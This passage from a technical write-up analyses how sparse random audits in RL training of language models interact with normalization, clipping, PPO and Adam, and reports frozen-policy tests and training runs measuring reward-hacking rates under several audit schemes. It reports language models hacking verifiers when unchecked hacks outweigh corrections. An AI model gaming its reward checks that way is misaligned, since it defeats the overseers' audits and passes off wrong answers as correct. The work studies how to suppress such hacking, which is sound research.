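The table gives the expected gradient for each method without an explicit factor of 1/p. The mixed case assumes that the dense reward covers every output.

| Method | Audit-only case | Mixed case |
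|---|---|---|
| Average over audited outputs only | ∇V | ∇D + ∇V if the program averages the two parts separately |
| Whole groups with probability q | q·∇V | ∇D + q·∇V, so verdicts need a factor of 1/q |
| Exactly n of B outputs | (n/B)·∇V | ∇D + (n/B)·∇V, so verdicts need a factor of B/n |
| Accumulate until n audits, then average over them | ∇V | ∇D + ∇V if the program averages the two parts separately |

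The first row leaves out batches without an audit. In the mixed case, skipping the audited part of those batches would slightly weaken the verdicts.

### Repairs to a standard pipeline

A trainer who can't replace a whole pipeline can still change its settings. Some changes remove a step's bias, while others only reduce it.

| Change | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Set the reward bound above the largest possible recorded reward | Restored |
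| Let a lower reward bound grow in proportion to 1/p | Less biased |
| Take one gradient step per batch of fresh samples, so that PPO's cap never acts | Restored |
| Divide the whole reward by one constant | Restored, apart from the step size |
| Raise Adam's β₂ | Less biased |
| Fix the KL weight | Restored for the reward minus the KL penalty |

In the shortcut example, the reward bound must be at least 199 at p = 0.01 and 1,999 at p = 0.001. A smaller bound that grows in proportion to 1/p keeps a roughly constant share of the penalty, as with gradient clipping.

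Dividing the dense and audited parts by separate constants, a and b, keeps the update linear but can change the goal. Training then follows ∇D/a + ∇V/b, which points in the intended direction for every policy only if a = b. Separate scaling is more useful for keeping GRPO's normalization on the dense part. The trainer can normalize the dense scores within each group, then add the audited part at a constant scale. Random audits cause no bias in this case because they are added after the division.

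The constant still has to be chosen carefully, because the right value depends on the mix of answers in the group. In the shortcut group with four answers of each kind, normalization increases the shortcut's lead on the dense score from 0.5 to 2, so the trainer has to multiply the verdicts by 4 to keep the same balance.

Averaging squared gradients over more steps makes Adam's divisor steadier but not constant. Freezing the divisor at values measured earlier would give each parameter its own fixed learning rate, which would make the step linear in the gradient. The average update would still improve the objective for small enough steps, although it would not be parallel to the gradient.

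### A test with a frozen policy

Trainers can measure the bias of their own pipeline without completing a training run:

1. Freeze the policy, sample a few hundred groups of outputs and save their dense rewards.
2. Have the expert audit every output once.
3. Compute the update that these complete verdicts justify.
4. Select random audits with probability p, hide the other verdicts and compute the update again. Restore the policy and repeat thousands of times.
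5. Compare the average of these updates with the fully audited one in direction and size.
6. Start with the raw gradient, then switch on normalization, clipping and the optimizer one at a time.

In the shortcut example, subtracting the group mean would change the average from −0.375 to −0.328, and then dividing by the group's standard deviation would change it to about +0.44. A trainer comparing these averages would see that the division reversed the sign.

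For the linear steps, the program needs to compute each output's ∇log π only once, and the gradient for each simulated batch is then a weighted sum of these values. Adam's steps depend on earlier gradients, so the program has to give it a long sequence of simulated gradients and add up the resulting steps without applying them. To test PPO's cap, the program runs all the training passes on a copy of the policy and measures how far the copy has moved.

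In a large model, noise can make a correct average look wrong. Suppose the noise in one update is 100 times as long as the true gradient. After 1,000 simulations, the noise in the average is about three times as long as the gradient, and the cosine between the average and the correct update is only about 0.3. Reaching 0.995 takes a million simulations. Measuring the average update's component along the fully audited update works better and needs far fewer simulations. The trainer can also split the simulations into two halves and take the dot product of their average updates. This estimates the squared length of the true average, because the noise in the two halves is independent.

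Nomand and colleagues ran such a test on a fixed block of parameters, with 50,000 simulations for each method. To save computation, their program starts every output but finishes only a random selection, so each reward has a known probability of being missing.

| Method | Bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance of finishing for every output, with weights | 0.0012 | 0.154 |
| Chances based on the opening text, with pair weights | 0.0019 | 0.145 |
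| Chances based on the opening text, without weights | 0.0227 | 0.050 |

With an error of 0.145 and 50,000 simulations, chance would produce an apparent bias of about 0.0017. The results with weights are therefore consistent with no bias, but the bias without weights is far too large to be due to chance.

Li and colleagues used a simpler measure that requires no gradients. They added up the advantage that an audit scheme leaves on hacks for about 1,000 prompts. A positive total predicts that hacking will continue, and a negative total predicts that it will nearly disappear. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 training runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance.

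The sign of the total was more informative than its size. One scheme had a more negative total than another but ended with 48% hacks, compared with 31% for the other. The test can also require more strict checks than training itself. One panel of 1,000 groups required 5,250, while the training run it helped to design used 1,498. The test's result applies only to the frozen policy, so the trainer should repeat the test as behaviors become more or less common.

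### Evidence from training runs

Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with most of the simple procedure: one update per batch, a constant denominator, no division by the standard deviation and no KL penalty. The model chose among four options, so the researchers could read its probabilities exactly. They calculated in advance the final probabilities that the expected updates should produce. In all 12 runs with an exact formula, the final probabilities differed from the prediction by at most 0.018 in total. This is good evidence that the expected update determines the outcome when rewards are of ordinary size and every output has a reward.

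Li and colleagues provide the closest test of rare audits. The table shows a single run of each scheme on Countdown-Code, with a 3-billion-parameter model that hacked about 25% of the time at the start. The percentages are for the last ten of 40 steps. A caught hack received −0.8, except in the weighted schemes, where the penalty was larger so that the average across all hacks was −0.8.

| Outputs checked | Hacks | Correct answers | Checks used |
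|---|---|---|---|
| All passing outputs | 0.1% | 48.1% | 5,089 |
| Random outputs, weighted | 0.8% | 38.7% | 1,341 |
| Random outputs, weighted, then divided by the standard deviation | 19.1% | 42.5% | 1,832 |
| Random groups, weighted after normalization | 2.2% | 39.8% | 1,429 |
| Random groups, not weighted | 50.1% | 40.4% | 2,368 |
| Groups with the fewest passing outputs first, not weighted | 0.1% | 43.2% | 1,403 |
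| The same selection, training only on checked groups | 0.0% | 43.9% | 1,322 |

The weights reduced hacking, but dividing by the standard deviation afterwards undid much of their effect, as expected from the arithmetic. Training only on checked groups also reduced hacking, but the answers grew longer, and 34% of answers to new problems never reached a conclusion.

Removing the division by the standard deviation also helped the scheme that starts with the groups that have the fewest passing outputs. In three pairs of runs, this change raised the share of correct answers late in training by 4 to 11 percentage points, but the model wrote 18% to 30% more text.

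*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports good results with a different design, which keeps the audit correction separate from the dense reward's update. Its experiment trained a small Qwen model to replace digits in a sequence, using an automatic check that covered only the last two digits. With ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of answers passed the check but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, auditing every accepted answer gave 97.2% accuracy, and auditing a random quarter of them gave 95.2%. The method removes any part of the correction that would change progress on the dense reward, so it does not reproduce the fully audited gradient. An adapted version failed in Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code test, where hacks rose to 65%.

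### When a small bias is worth having

A biased method can have a smaller mean squared error than an unbiased one, because this error is the squared bias plus the variance. In Nomand and colleagues' frozen test, leaving out the weights cut this error by about two thirds. In their training runs, however, the measured error was higher without the weights, and average accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.1%.

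Li and colleagues make the strongest case for accepting some bias. Their scheme checks the groups with the fewest passing outputs first. It doesn't reproduce full auditing on average, but it beat weighted random checks of single outputs by 6 to 12 percentage points on new problems in three pairs of runs. It beat the weighted group correction by 8 to 11.5 points. Checking everything scored within about two points of the biased scheme, so the weighted methods didn't do worse because they aimed for the fully audited update. In one run, checking groups with few passing outputs more often recovered most of the loss while keeping the group correction unbiased.

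However, all of these runs used AdamW, clipped the gradient at 1 and took two steps per batch, so the parameter updates were biased even in the weighted schemes, whose raw gradients were unbiased. Some of the weighted schemes' loss may come from how these operations handled large corrections, so the runs don't isolate the effect of noise in a fully linear procedure.

The biased scheme also stopped working when checks were rarer. On LeetCode problems, it nearly eliminated hacking when the program checked 20% of passing outputs. When the program checked only 10%, hacks made up 40% and 45% of outputs late in training in two runs, because the unchecked hacks outweighed the corrections. With the same 10% checked, the weighted group correction reduced hacking to 0.8% in its only run.

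Noise averages out over many small steps but a constant bias accumulates, so a trainer should accept a bias only if the frozen-policy test shows that it is small and doesn't reverse the ranking of important behaviors. The test has to use the actual audit probability, because a scheme that is safe at 20% may not be safe at 1%. All of these experiments checked at least 10% of passing outputs.
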